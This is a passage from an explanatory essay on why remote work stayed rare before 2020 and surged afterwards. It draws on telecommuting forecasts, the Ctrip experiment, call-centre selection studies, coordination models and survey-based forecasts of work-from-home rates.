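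The study also expected few jobs to move abroad, partly because it thought machines would soon take over the routine ones. It mentioned that New York Life processed insurance in Ireland, that American Airlines had moved ticket processing to Barbados and that Motorola had programmers in India and China. It was right about the tickets, since airlines had largely given up paper by 2008, but it underestimated how many programming and call centre jobs would move. By 2019 about four million people worked in India's software and business services industry, mostly for foreign clients, and the Philippines had more than a million people in similar work.

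To an American manager, offshoring dispersed jobs to the other side of the world, but many of them went to one city, Bangalore, which Glaeser describes as crammed with smart, connected people. Nearly all these moves were from one office to another. A clerk in Sioux Falls or a programmer in Bangalore still travelled to a building every morning to sit with colleagues, even though the work reached them by wire. Software companies also had their staff come in. Moss cites a 1997 report that Microsoft, whose employees were all "fully wired", expected them on its campus every day unless they were travelling.

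## Why few people worked from home before 2020

In the late 1990s, slow home internet connections still gave office workers a technical reason to commute. That reason weakened quickly. Barrero and colleagues note that the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from zero in 2000 to more than 70% in 2018, and that Zoom, Slack and Dropbox appeared in the same period. Anyone with a laptop and broadband could then hold a video call for almost nothing.

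Remote work grew much more slowly than broadband, which suggests that slow connections were not the main obstacle. Broadband spread by about four percentage points a year. In census data, the share of employees working mainly at home rose from 1.4% in 2000 to 3.6% in 2018, or about an eighth of a point a year. The share of workers who did any work at home on a given day rose from 18.6% in 2003 to 23.7% in 2018, about a third of a point a year, according to Harley Frazis, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

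Remote work was rare even in jobs that need little more than a computer and a headset. Emanuel and Harrington (2023), in *Working Remotely?*, report that 6.8% of phone workers and 12.4% of programmers worked at home in 2019, compared with 5.6% of all workers. Firms with the same technology made different choices. In the early 2010s, JetBlue's call-centre staff all worked at home, American Airlines' were not allowed to, and some of United's did.

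Many people who could work at home did so only a little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Flexibilities and Work Schedules* found that in 2017–18, 29% of wage and salary workers could work at home, 25% did so at least occasionally, and only 15% ever spent a whole working day there. Among those who worked at home, 23% did it to catch up on work, which doesn't save a commute when it's done in the evening.

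Senior staff were also freer to work outside the office. In *Half Of US Information Workers Split Time Between Office And Remote Locations* (2011), the technology research firm Forrester reported that 53% of ordinary information workers were tied to the office, against 35% of managers and 10% of directors and executives. Executives travel more, which explains part of the difference, but the people who decided whether others could work elsewhere were still the most likely to do so themselves.

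### Two forecasts for 2016

Forrester's 2009 report *Telecommuting Will Rise To Include 43% Of US Workers By 2016* forecast that the number of American telecommuters would grow from 34 million to 63 million by 2016, or about 9% a year. The starting figure came from a survey of 61,033 American and Canadian consumers. Forrester expected growth because home equipment was improving, employees wanted to save time and petrol, and managers who worked at home themselves would become more comfortable letting others do it.

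Forrester defined telecommuters loosely, as anyone who worked at home at least occasionally. Its examples of the least frequent telecommuters were people who worked at home on snow days or on the Friday before a long weekend.

Mann and Adkins, in *America's Coming Workplace*, reported from a survey by the polling firm Gallup that 43% of employees worked remotely at least some of the time in 2016. That figure seems to match the forecast exactly, but it counts any time spent working in a different place from one's co-workers, so it includes lorry drivers and sales representatives on the road. Transport, construction and retail were among the industries where remote time grew fastest. By Gallup's count, 13% of all employees spent at least four-fifths of their time away from colleagues, about four times the share who worked at home for half the week or more.

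The Bureau of Labor Statistics asked something closer to Forrester's question. Its 25% for 2017–18 is about 36 million employees. Even if all of the roughly 15 million self-employed Americans had also worked at home, the total would have been 12 million short of the forecast. The bureau's *Job Flexibilities and Work Schedules Summary* (2026) gives the latest figure, for 2024–25, as 34%, or 51 million. Employees alone had therefore still not reached Forrester's number eight years after its date, even after a pandemic. Forrester's 34 million for 2009 was already about a quarter of American workers, so either Forrester counted generously or the share barely grew over the next eight years.

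The Telework Research Network, a research group, made a much better forecast in 2011. It counted only employees who teleworked regularly, which in its data meant about half the week or more, and extended the existing trend from 2.9 million in 2009 to 4.9 million in 2016. *Telecommuting Statistics*, a later page based on census data, gives a figure of 5 million for 2018, so the forecast was at most about two years early. Citrix Online, which sold remote-access software, had helped pay for the work and would presumably have preferred a higher forecast.

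The press release, Albany CEO's *New Study Reveals Pent-up Demand for Telework* (2011), also says that 63 million Americans had jobs compatible with telework. Forrester expected the same number to be telecommuting by 2016, so it had in effect predicted that everyone with a compatible job would telework within seven years.

Some forecasters admitted their error early. The *Herman Trend Alert*, a business newsletter reprinted by AftermarketNews, wrote "We were all wrong," referring to Forrester as well as itself. It cited the fact that only 2.3% of the workforce was at home more than half the time in 2009, a far stricter test than Forrester had used for its own forecast.

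### The trial at Ctrip

Many managers doubted that people would work properly without supervision. The best evidence on this before 2020 came from Ctrip, China's largest travel agency, which had 16,000 employees. Ctrip's executives wanted to save office space because rents in Shanghai were rising rapidly, but they worried that call-centre staff, most of them in their early twenties, would shirk at home.

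Bloom, Liang and colleagues believe that their study at Ctrip, reported in *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015), was the first randomised experiment on working from home. James Liang was Ctrip's co-founder and chairman, and was also studying for a doctorate at Stanford.

Ctrip asked the 994 employees who handled flight and hotel bookings whether they wanted to work at home four days a week, and 503 said yes. Of these, 249 qualified by having at least six months' service, broadband and a room to themselves. Liang held a public draw, which assigned the 131 with even-numbered birthdays to work at home and the other 118 to stay in the office. For nine months from December 2010, both groups did the same work on the same shifts, with the same equipment and pay scheme. Nilles's trial in the 1970s had no comparison group of this kind.

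Among the 134 people who took customers' calls, those working from home answered 13% more. Most of the gain came from spending 9% more minutes on the phone, because they took shorter breaks, started on time more often and took fewer sick days. They also handled slightly more calls a minute, which they said was because home was quieter. The quality of their calls did not change. Over the nine months, 17% of the home group quit, compared with 35% of the office group. Performance also rose across the whole group of 249.

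Without the office group for comparison, Ctrip would probably have concluded that working from home reduced output. Business was slowing because the Shanghai Expo had ended and competition had increased, so the home workers' output fell from the previous year, though by less than the office group's. A manager running an ordinary pilot, with no comparison group, would have seen only the drop and might well have ended the scheme.

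Ctrip estimated that each home worker saved it about $1,900 a year. Of this, $1,400 came from office space and equipment, $260 from lower turnover and only $230 from better performance. The scheme would therefore have saved money even if output had not risen.

Working from home may have hurt employees' chances of promotion. By September 2012, 17 home workers had been promoted or moved to a more advanced job, compared with 23 in the smaller office group. Good performers are more likely to be promoted and the home group was performing better, so Bloom and colleagues compared people with similar performance. They estimated that working from home cut the chance of promotion by about half. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 40 promotions. Some home workers may also have avoided promotion because it meant going back to the office.

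When the trial ended, Ctrip let everyone choose where to work. About two-thirds of the office group chose to stay in the office, though all of them had volunteered to work from home ten months earlier. The share of the home group who returned to the office is about half in the article's text, but 27 of the 110 still employed, or about a quarter, in the notes to one analysis. Most people who changed their minds gave loneliness as the reason, which surprised the managers. Those who had done badly at home were more likely to return, and the performance gain among home workers then rose to 22%.

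The trial answered the executives' question for a job that suits remote work unusually well. Agents rarely needed to work together, a computer logged every call, and about half their pay depended on performance.

### Who takes a remote job

Even if people work as well at home as in the office, a firm may worry about who will apply for its remote jobs. Emanuel and Harrington examined this in the call centres of a large American retailer, which began hiring remote staff in 2018. When the pandemic closed its offices in April 2020, it had 344 employees who had been hired to work remotely and 1,592 who had been hired to work on site. A computer sent calls at random to whoever was free in each queue, so the two groups dealt with similar customers. The remote staff answered 12% fewer calls an hour.

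Working at home could have slowed these people down, or slower workers could have chosen the remote jobs. Emanuel and Harrington used the closure to separate the two explanations. The pandemic affected everyone, but only the on-site staff changed where they worked. Their output fell 4% relative to that of people who were already remote, which is the effect of working at home. The other 8% difference remained when everyone was at home, so it came from slower workers having chosen the remote jobs.

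The figure for how working at home affects productivity is less certain than the figure for selection. In their 2021 draft, *"Working" Remotely?*, Emanuel and Harrington found that remote work raised productivity by 7–8%, but in the 2023 version they found that it lowered productivity by 4%. This may be partly because the later version used records of when each person was due to take calls, which existed only from 2019. In both versions, the people who chose remote jobs were less productive.

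New recruits provide further evidence on selection. By early 2021 a return to the office seemed a long way off, so "on-site" jobs differed little from remote ones. Among people who joined then, the productivity gap between the two had disappeared. Another researcher found a similar pattern at the US Patent Office, where remote workers were less productive only if they had joined after the remote programme began.

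Good workers have a reason to avoid remote jobs if those jobs make promotion less likely. Within a year of joining the retailer, 44% of on-site staff had been promoted, compared with 21% of remote staff. Remote staff also had less training and fewer meetings with their managers. An ambitious applicant would sensibly choose the office, even if they would have worked well at home, and managers could then reasonably be wary of applicants who chose remote work.

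Emanuel and Harrington put a price on this for each hour that someone works remotely:

| | Gain or loss to the firm per hour |
|---|---|
| Office space saved | +$0.96 |
| Fewer calls completed because of working at home | −$0.63 |
| Net, if remote and on-site staff are equally able | +$0.33 |
| Less productive people applying | −$1.16 |
| Net, for a firm acting alone | −$0.83 |

If every firm offered remote jobs on equal terms, each would gain 33 cents an hour, because the less productive workers would be spread among them. If only one firm offered remote jobs, it would attract those workers and lose 83 cents an hour. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. The published version, Emanuel and Harrington (2024), adds savings from lower turnover and reaches the same conclusion.

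The model explains only part of the shortage of remote jobs. In the model, 84% of call-centre workers would work remotely if firms cooperated, and 62% would if each firm protected itself against selection by paying remote staff about 5% less. The actual share of phone workers at home in 2019 was 6.8%. Selection therefore accounts for 22 points of the 77-point gap, or less than a third.

The retailer could also avoid this problem by choosing remote workers from staff it already knew. Before the pandemic, it had let 229 people who started on site move to remote work, and they were no less productive than their colleagues once everyone was at home. Many employers seem to have treated remote work as a privilege for people they already trusted, which kept the numbers small.

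### Recalls, and a law that encouraged telework

Some companies with plenty of technology and experience brought people back to the office. In 2013 Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, ordered remote employees to return. Gallup's *Remote Workers Log More Hours and Are Slightly More Engaged* reports that the company argued people at home had fewer chances to collaborate. Best Buy and Bank of America also ended or cut back their programmes. In 2017 IBM, which had promoted remote work for decades, reportedly ended it for marketing, engineering and other roles. According to Mann and Adkins, leaders at all four companies cited teamwork and communication as reasons.

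The Ctrip trial can't show that the four companies were wrong to recall their staff, because its agents hardly worked together. At the American retailer, new staff kept customers on hold for about a quarter longer once they began working from home, apparently because they could no longer turn to a neighbour for help. Emanuel and Harrington also cite studies of emergency operators and Microsoft engineers that suggest communication is harder at a distance. But none of the four companies is known to have run its own trial. Yahoo and IBM were also struggling at the time, and a recall can shake up a workforce or shrink it without redundancies.

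The recalls of remote staff to the office attracted more attention than their effect on overall remote work deserved. The share of employees who told Gallup they worked remotely at least sometimes still rose from 39% in 2012 to 43% in 2016. But managers considering a remote-work programme now had prominent examples of companies that had tried it and given it up.

The federal government tried to expand telework. The Telework Enhancement Act of 2010 required every agency to write a telework policy, decide which employees were eligible and tell them so, but each arrangement still required an agreement between the employee and a manager. By the government's own counts, the share of federal employees who did any telework rose from roughly one in seven in 2012 to a little over one in five in 2019. That was faster growth than in most private-sector measures. Most federal employees still did none,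 and many of them, such as airport screeners and prison guards, had jobs that could not be done from home.

Agencies also struggled to show what telework achieved. In a federal review quoted by Gallup, all the agencies examined could document some benefits, but only two could document any costs. Forrester (2009) had likewise warned its business clients that the benefits were hard to quantify.

### Why didn't rivals copy Ctrip?

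Bloom and colleagues forecast at the end of their article that other firms were likely to copy Ctrip, but few did. According to Emanuel and Harrington, Ctrip itself later dropped the scheme because people came to see remote work as something only unproductive workers would choose. Before the company, by then called Trip.com, ran a new trial of hybrid work in 2021, its staff had been in the office every day, according to slides published by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024).

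In one experiment, working from home raised output, halved resignations and saved rent. In another, American call-centre applicants were willing to give up 8% of their pay for it. In *Productivity Effects of Remote Work*, Harrington asks whether few people worked from home because firms were making a mistake or for some other reason.

Ctrip's executives gave two reasons for not having tried working from home sooner. The company would pay the full cost of an experiment, and if it worked, rivals would copy it and compete away the profit. The managers also had little to gain from a success and could damage their careers with a failure. Liang, who owned a large stake in the company and had no career there to protect, had to persuade them. These reasons explain well why no company tried it first, but much less well why so few adopted it once the results were public and free.

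Perhaps other firms judged that the results didn't apply to them. That would have been a reasonable view for an engineering team, and even call centres may have been right to doubt that output would rise. The American retailer based only about 3% of pay on performance, compared with half at Ctrip, and its output fell. In a later field experiment in India, data-entry staff were 18% less productive at home. But output was only a small part of Ctrip's gain, and the retailer would have saved nearly $2,000 a year in office costs for each full-time remote worker. To save that money, a firm has to give up the space, which is hard to do in the middle of a lease or when only a few people have left.

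Employees may also have wanted remote work less than forecasters assumed, at least in the form offered. Half of Ctrip's staff did not volunteer to work from home, and many who did later changed their minds. Ctrip offered four days a week at home or none. Letting people choose how many days might have suited those who felt lonely at home. Ctrip considered this but thought it too complex to run alongside the experiment.

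Remote work may also have been more valuable when many firms adopted it together, in which case no firm could have discovered its full value alone. Ctrip's trial could not test this, because its agents worked by themselves and already dealt with customers by telephone.

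## What the pandemic changed in 2020

In March 2020, firms that had chosen not to follow Ctrip in letting employees work remotely had to send their office staff home. By May, 42% of respondents to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA) were working from home.

That spring Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They used a government database that describes the work in each occupation, and ruled out any occupation in which, for example, most people worked outdoors every day or hardly ever used e-mail. The remaining jobs paid 46% of all wages. May 2020 was the first month in which a maximum-potential forecast would have been roughly right. The SWAA figure is a little higher, probably in part because many people stayed at home and did whatever share of their job they could.

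Office work could continue because home broadband, Zoom and similar tools were already in place. Davis argues that the same virus would not have caused a comparable shift twenty years earlier. Nobody can test that, but it is hard to dispute, because an office worker sent home in 2000 would have had a telephone, a dial-up connection and whatever paper they could carry.

Communications technology only partly explains why people kept working at home after the emergency. Weekly COVID deaths in the United States fell from a peak of 70 per million in January 2021 to fewer than 10 after March 2022, yet in June 2023 Americans still worked 28% of their full paid days at home. Economists have two main explanations. One is that people learned something from being forced to try working at home, and the other is that everyone changed at the same time.

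### What a forced trial can teach

Davis sets out the information explanation with a small model. Suppose that in 2019 every worker and employer believes that people get 10% less done at home, and that workers would give up 5% of their pay to work there. Nobody works at home, because the expected loss is bigger than the pay cut workers would accept. Then a pandemic sends everyone home for months. Half find that they do as badly as expected, and the other half find that they get more done than expected, by a percentage Davis calls Δ.

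If Δ is below 5, the loss is still more than 5% and everyone goes back to the office. If Δ is between 5 and 10, the pleasantly surprised half stay at home and get slightly less done than they would in the office. They get more done at home only if Δ is above 10.

With Δ at 8, half the workforce stays at home and each of those workers produces 2% less, so output across the economy falls by 1%. The change is still worth making, because each of them values being at home at 5% of their pay. The fact that remote work lasted is therefore not evidence that it raises output. The result would also have been hard to forecast, since in the model a surprise of 4% has no lasting effect and a surprise of 6% keeps half the workforce at home.

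The risk of experimenting does not fully explain why firms learned so little about working from home before 2020. James Gorman, then chief executive of Morgan Stanley, said in 2020 that if someone had suggested three months earlier that 90% of the firm's employees could work from home, it would have been "a test I'm not prepared to take", because the consequences of being wrong were so serious. But Morgan Stanley could have sent a few hundred people home at very little risk, as Ctrip did.

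### Why a small trial gives a different answer

Davis points out that a law firm could have tried remote work before the pandemic, but not while the courts, its clients, its rivals and its suppliers were also working remotely. Such a trial would have measured only the effects of one firm working remotely.

In a hypothetical office, each person who works from home for a day gains 6 units in saved time and money. They also lose 10 units multiplied by the share of colleagues who are on site, because those colleagues talk and decide things without them.

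| Share of colleagues at home | Saving | Cost | Net gain from staying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | +6 |

A person who stays home loses 4 if everyone else is on site, while each person gains 6 if everyone is at home. Once more than 40% are at home, anyone still coming in would do better to stay home, so everyone ends up at home. Below 40%, the people at home would do better to come in, and the office fills up again.

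Everyone in this office would be better off if they all worked from home, but anyone who did so alone would be worse off. A manager who sends a tenth of the staff home will find each of them 3 a day worse off and end the pilot. The manager will be right about the pilot but wrong about what would happen if everyone went home. The firm could pay people to stay home, starting at just over 4 a day and paying less as more joined, until 40% were at home. But if the people they work with include clients and courts, no single firm can pay them all. A pandemic sends everyone home at once, which passes the 40% threshold without the firm having to persuade anyone.

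A coordination barrier is a reason to think that the length of a shock matters, even though the arithmetic alone suggests that one week at home would be enough to overcome it. When the office reopens, people have to guess what their colleagues will do, and a person who expects more than 60% of them to be on site is better off going in too. After a week, everyone expects everyone else to return. After a year, that expectation is much weaker, because some colleagues have moved away and the firm may have given up a floor.

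Most people who work at home now split their week between home and the office, but the example predicts that offices will stay empty for good because it leaves out the value of being together. Suppose that having everyone in is worth 8 to each person on days with important meetings and 2 on other days. If people choose the same days, the office is worth more than home on meeting days, by 8 to 6, and home is worth more on other days, by 6 to 2. Hybrid workers roughly follow this pattern. According to slides published by MIT, coordination squeezes their office days into Tuesday to Thursday.

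The barrier can also keep people at home. If everyone else is at home on a meeting day, a person who goes in gives up the saving of 6 and gains nothing. An employer who orders everyone in on Tuesdays may be solving the same kind of problem that once kept everyone in the office all week.

### Surprises, plans and lockdowns

The evidence for learning comes mainly from surveys asking workers how working from home compared with what they had expected in 2019. In American data collected up to March 2021, nearly six in ten said they were more productive at home than expected and 14% said they were less productive, according to the business school Chicago Booth. On average, reported productivity was 7% above expectations.

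In *Working from Home Around the World*, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2022) asked workers in 27 countries the same question in mid-2021 and early 2022. Only 13% had done worse than they expected and nearly a third had done about as well, so more than half had done better. Workers in every country did better than they expected on average, and the more a worker's results exceeded expectations, the more days at home their employer planned for them after the pandemic. The information explanation predicts this, because employers should keep the arrangement where it worked.

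But workers reported both the surprise and their employer's plans, so those who liked being at home may have overstated both. Aksoy and colleagues cite a separate survey of managers in 25 countries that helps address this possible bias. Managers who rated their company's experience of telework more highly wanted more of it in future, even after allowing for how much telework the company already did.

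The surprises people reported in 2020 could have come from everyone changing together as easily as from earlier beliefs that had been too pessimistic. In the office example, someone might have believed correctly in 2019 that a day at home would leave them 4 worse off. In 2020, with all their colleagues at home too, they would find that it left them 6 better off. They would report a very pleasant surprise even though their earlier belief had been correct.

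If the gains in efficiency at home had depended on everyone working there, they should have shrunk as offices refilled. *Productivity and Welfare Implications of the Shift to WFH* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) tracked how efficient people who could work at home thought they were there, compared with on site. The figure rose during 2021 and held steady into 2023, when Americans were again doing most of their workdays on site. This is rough evidence that people had learned to work better at home, though by then video calls were so routine that an absent colleague missed less than in 2019.

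Davis's figures for March 2024 show that 40% of meetings had at least one person taking part remotely, based on a survey that asked 2,142 workers about one randomly chosen meeting each. Among people who worked on site every day, the share was about 23%. Someone who comes in five days a week can no longer count on meeting in person, so the office has lost some of the advantage it had when everyone was there. There is no comparable figure from before the pandemic.

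The stigma of working at home also faded. In SWAA data cited by the World Economic Forum (2021), 28.3% of respondents said that opinions of home working among people they knew had not changed and 6.6% said they had got worse, which leaves about 65% reporting an improvement. The stigma depends partly on how many people work at home. At the American retailer that Emanuel and Harrington studied, less productive people had tended to choose remote jobs, so choosing one could reflect badly on an applicant. When everybody was at home, employers could not infer anything about people from where they worked.

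Lockdowns varied widely in length between countries, which gives a better test of whether the forced trial of home working itself mattered. Aksoy and colleagues built an index of how strict and how long each country's restrictions had been. An increase of two standard deviations in the index was associated with an extra 0.27 planned days a week at home, against an average of 0.7. COVID deaths per head made no discernible difference, though the researchers had expected them to. That counts against the idea that people kept working from home mainly because they were still afraid of infection.

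*A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) compared office workers within Australia, so its results can't be explained by differences between countries, as those of the 27-country comparison might be. Three states had long lockdowns and the others had much lighter ones. Through 2023, office workers in those three states worked at home 43% more than similar workers in the other states. The difference was half a day a week, which implies about 1.7 days against 1.2. The gap was larger where lockdowns were longer.

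All of these workers had the same tools and largely the same national news. By 2022 anyone in Perth could have read that Melbourne's offices had coped well. If general information were enough, the other states should have caught up by 2023, but they had not. Either people learn only by trying remote work in their own jobs, or more than knowledge persisted. Ketter and colleagues find that employers had cut office space and advertised more remote and hybrid jobs, while employees had moved away from city centres and spent money on home offices. Each of these changes makes it harder for everyone to return to their earlier working arrangements.

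Information alone can be enough to change people's behaviour when they don't have to coordinate. In February 2014 a 48-hour strike shut part of the London Underground and forced commuters to find other routes. Three economists who studied travel records found that about one in twenty kept the new route afterwards. NZ Herald's *What can we learn from the great WFH experiment?* uses the strike to argue that the crucial step in 2020 was information rather than investment. But a commuter can change route without coordinating with anyone. The article also relies on an early finding by Emanuel and Harrington that remote work raised productivity, which a later version of their paper reversed.

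### How much did the forced trial explain?

In the revised version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, Barrero and colleagues use more than 250,000 survey responses to model an economy in which hours, output and the place of work depend on the choices of workers and firms. They estimate that experimentation prompted by the pandemic accounts for over 90% of the rise in working from home from 2019 to the level at which it has since settled. In their model, going back to 2019 arrangements would lower output per hour by 3.5% and workers' welfare by 2.6% on average, with large differences between people.

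The 3.5% figure counts commuting time as working time. On that measure, someone who works 40 hours and commutes for 4 would raise their output per hour by 10% if they stopped commuting, without producing anything more. Much of the loss from going back may therefore be lost time rather than lost output. In their 2021 version, Barrero, Bloom and Davis put the gain from home working at 5% and expected only about a fifth of it to appear in official productivity figures. The 2023 version still found a loss from returning to 2019 working patterns, but a much smaller one, of 1.3% counting commuting and getting ready for work, and 0.3% as official statistics would measure it.

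The 2023 equations show how such a model gets from surveys to productivity. Leaving out unpaid extra work, one person's output is

A × [office hours + B × (home hours)^α]

Here A is how productive the person is in general, B is how well suited they are to working at home, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra home hour produce less than the one before. Because nobody can observe B, the researchers infer it from how much the person works at home, assuming that the firm moves hours home until the last one produces exactly as much as an hour in the office.

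The total output of the home hours, measured in office hours, equals their number divided by α. If someone with a 40-hour week works 16 hours at home and α is 0.95, those 16 hours produce as much as 16.8 office hours, a gain of 2.1% over the whole week. If α is 0.9, they produce as much as 17.8, a gain of 4.4%. Because α is below 1 and firms are assumed to choose well, anyone who splits the week must show some gain, and its size depends on α. The researchers set α so that the results came as close as possible to workers' own ratings of their efficiency.

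The estimate would be less reliable if either of those foundations were weaker. Some firms may allow home working because they fear resignations, in which case the days at home are partly a form of pay and are weaker evidence about output. The researchers partly dealt with this in 2023 by running a second version in which each worker had a preferred number of home days. The loss of output from going back was similar (0.7% instead of 0.9%).

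Workers' ratings of their own efficiency are also an unreliable measure of what employers gain. Those who could work at home rated themselves 7.8% more efficient there on average, but 84% of those who felt more efficient cited saved commuting time as a reason. In experiments that measured output directly, working at home raised output at Ctrip but lowered it among data-entry staff in India.

The 2023 model also assumes that a person's output depends on their own hours and location, not on where anyone else works, so it can't represent a coordination barrier. If remote work became more productive because everyone went home together, the model would treat the improvement as something each person had discovered separately. The figure of over 90% is therefore better read as the share of the rise that came from being forced to experiment at scale, whether that corrected pessimistic beliefs or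 overcame the coordination barrier. It does not show that pessimistic beliefs were nine-tenths of what had held remote work back.

The 2023 model also does not follow people over time, so if new staff learn less at home, it could miss harm that takes years to appear. Davis notes that it also leaves out a gain, because firms get better at managing remote work with practice. The latest data raise a mild doubt about whether the pandemic taught people the true value of home working once and for all. Among people with graduate degrees, the SWAA share of days at home fell from 36.0% in 2023 to 32.7% so far in 2026. If the lesson had been permanent, there would be little reason for a slow decline, although some employers may simply have gained more power to insist on attendance.

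Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova (2025), in *Why Remote Work Stuck*, explain the rise very differently. From 2019 and 2024 worker data, they attribute 60% of it to workers valuing flexibility more, 30% to better technology and 10% to changes in the mix of skills. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who discovered in 2020 that they liked working at home would count as a change in preferences in one model and as a lesson from the forced trial in the other. The two also measure the rise differently, at 9.1 percentage points in one and about 18 in the other. But the 30% for technology is hard to reconcile with a forced trial that explains over 90%, unless the trial led firms to buy and improve the technology. The share of new US patent applications for video-conferencing and other remote-work technology nearly doubled after the pandemic began, which gives some support to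 that explanation.

The 2023 model is also a reason not to treat the working arrangements of 2020 as the goal. It estimates that output would be 10.9% lower than under the arrangements of 2022–23 if everyone who could work at home did so all week, and 0.9% lower if people returned to the arrangements of 2019. The larger figure depends heavily on a guess that people who now never work at home would do badly there.

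### Shocks that did not last

Earlier shocks had also made commuting difficult. The oil embargo that began in October 1973 lasted about five months, and petrol prices rose by about a third. On 17 October 1989 the Loma Prieta earthquake brought down part of the Bay Bridge between Oakland and San Francisco, and an elevated freeway in Oakland. The bridge reopened after a month, but the freeway took years to replace. Some employers let people work at home for a while, but neither event had much lasting effect. According to time diaries, Americans worked 0.6% of their full paid days at home in 1975, compared with 0.4% in 1965. The share working mainly at home was no higher in 2000 than in 1990.

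| | Oil crisis, 1973–74 | California earthquake, 1989 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About five months | A month until the bridge reopened | A year or more for many offices |
| Who it affected | Drivers across the country | One metropolitan area | Offices in most of the world |
| Other ways to reach the office | Car-pools, buses, trains | Trains, ferries, other bridges | None while the office was shut |
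| Equipment at home | Telephone and paper | Telephone, sometimes a slow modem | Broadband, video calls, shared files |

In the worked example, the oil crisis raises the saving from a day at home. If that saving rose from 6 to 8, a person staying home alone would still lose 2, so nobody would switch and the group would never get near 40%. A more expensive commute would keep people home only if the saving outweighed the whole cost of being the only one absent. In the actual crisis, most people found it easier to share a car. The earthquake kept some people away from the office, but their colleagues across the bay and their clients in Los Angeles and New York could still get to work.

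The three cases differ in every respect at once, so it is impossible to tell from them alone which difference mattered most. Other comparisons help a little. The Australian states had the same technology, and the longer lockdowns left larger effects, so length seems to matter on its own. The 2009 swine flu pandemic suggests that technology is not enough. More than 60% of American adults had broadband at home by then, but most offices stayed open and remote work continued its slow climb. I can't confidently rank the causes from these cases, but a shock that lets most offices stay open seems very unlikely to move them to remote work.

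### Did anyone forecast a pandemic as the trigger?

Public health planners foresaw that people would work at home during a pandemic, but expected them to go back to their workplaces afterward. The US government's 2007 guidance on slowing an influenza pandemic listed telework among the ways to reduce contact at work, and the Telework Enhancement Act of 2010 required federal agencies to include telework in their emergency plans.

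The people who forecast telecommuting expected a lasting but gradual change. None of them, from Nilles to Forrester, included a sudden shock in their forecasts, and nobody seems to have predicted that a pandemic would make remote work permanent. Barrero and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, as of 2019, a gradual rise had seemed reasonable to expect. Bloom, who had run the Ctrip trial and knew the evidence well, said that home working in the pandemic had been "far more productive than I or pretty much anyone else predicted".

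A forecaster in 2015 could not have known the date of the next pandemic, but there had been four since 1918, so it was reasonable to expect another within a few decades. It was harder to foresee that it would close offices for long enough, and in enough places at once, that people would keep working at home afterward. That required a view about why so few people already did. Someone who blamed slow connections would have expected no permanent change, since connections were already good. But a forecaster who blamed untested beliefs about working at home, or the need for everyone to switch together, could have predicted that a long and general closure of offices would have lasting effects, without predicting when one would happen. The first well-known forecasts of that kind came after the closure had begun, including the one by Barrero and colleagues that 20–22% of workdays would still be worked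 at home after the pandemic.

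## Forecasts made since 2020 and how they have fared

In January 2021 Barrero and colleagues forecast that Americans would do about 22% of their full workdays at home after the pandemic, and in April they lowered the figure to 20%. Americans were then doing about 45% of their paid work at home, up from 5% before the pandemic by the researchers' measure at the time. In the same survey the share was 28% in mid-2023, and they recorded monthly figures from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026.

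The two forecasts were therefore between four and eight points too low. They were closer than the two simplest guesses, that people would keep working where they did in early 2021 or return to where they worked in 2019, each of which would have missed by about 20 points. But the midpoint between 5% and 45%, which is 25%, would have been closer than either published forecast. The survey's reasons for ruling out both extremes deserve more credit than its exact number.

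### Asking workers what their employers planned

Each month Barrero and colleagues asked SWAA respondents how many full days a week their employer planned for them to work at home after the pandemic, in 2022 and later. They counted each planned day as 20% of a working week and averaged the answers. If six workers in ten report no home days, three report two and one reports five, the forecast is (3 × 40 + 100) ÷ 10, or 22%.

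Some workers said their employer had not discussed working from home or announced a policy on it. Barrero and colleagues counted them as working no days at home, reasoning that employers seldom raise the subject with people whose jobs rule it out. This cautious choice may explain much of the error. The average over all survey waves to March 2021 was 21.3%. If a fifth of workers had been in this group and had later worked at home as much as everyone else, the same answers would have implied nearly 27%.

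The details of the error fit this explanation. In March 2021 employers planned at least one home day a week for about 32% of workers, who would have averaged about three and a half days each. In the year to August 2026, 38% of full-time employees worked at home at least one day a week, averaging a little over three days. The survey was roughly right about how many days home workers would spend at home but underestimated the share of people who would work there, which the zeros would have lowered.

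The length of the pandemic probably also mattered. In the first survey waves, the researchers asked about life "After COVID" in 2021, but they changed the year to 2022 when it became clear that the pandemic would last longer. After the April forecast came out, the Delta and Omicron waves delayed many returns to the office. In Australia, longer closures led to more home working afterwards, so employers' plans from early 2021 probably allowed for too little of it.

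The researchers reported a standard error of 0.2 points on their 21.3% average, so the outcome for 2023 was more than 30 standard errors away. That error reflects how precisely they had measured plans in 2020 and 2021, not how far employers would depart from them.

Employers made a similar mistake when researchers asked them directly. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives forecast the share for their own firms:

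| Who gave the answer | Date | Share of full days at home after the pandemic | Later figure in the same survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, on their firms' plans | May 2020 | 18% | 20% (November 2024) |
| Executives, on their firms' plans | February 2021 | 15% | 20% (November 2024) |
| Workers, on their employers' plans | January 2021 | 22% | 28% (mid-2023), about 26% (2026) |
| Workers, on their employers' plans | April 2021 | 20% | 28% (mid-2023), about 26% (2026) |
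| Workers, on what they would like | January 2021 | 46.5% | 28% (mid-2023), about 26% (2026) |

The executives forecast less accurately in February 2021 than they had nine months earlier, although they had far more experience to go on. Vaccination had started by then, and perhaps they expected life to return to normal more completely than it did.

Workers' wishes were the least accurate of the three predictors, at about 20 points too high. They had also predicted poorly in San Diego in 1992. The gap between wishes and practice has since narrowed a lot. Among people who have worked at home since 2020, the number of days they want at home and the number they get now differ by about half a day a week, according to Barrero and colleagues.

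### Expecting the office to empty

Some business leaders thought home working had gone so well that much of it would become permanent. In May 2020 Mark Zuckerberg said about half of Facebook's employees could be working remotely within five to ten years. That month Twitter told its staff they could work from home forever. Heyward Donigan, who ran the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, said the company had adapted "unbelievably well" and could now hire and manage people remotely.

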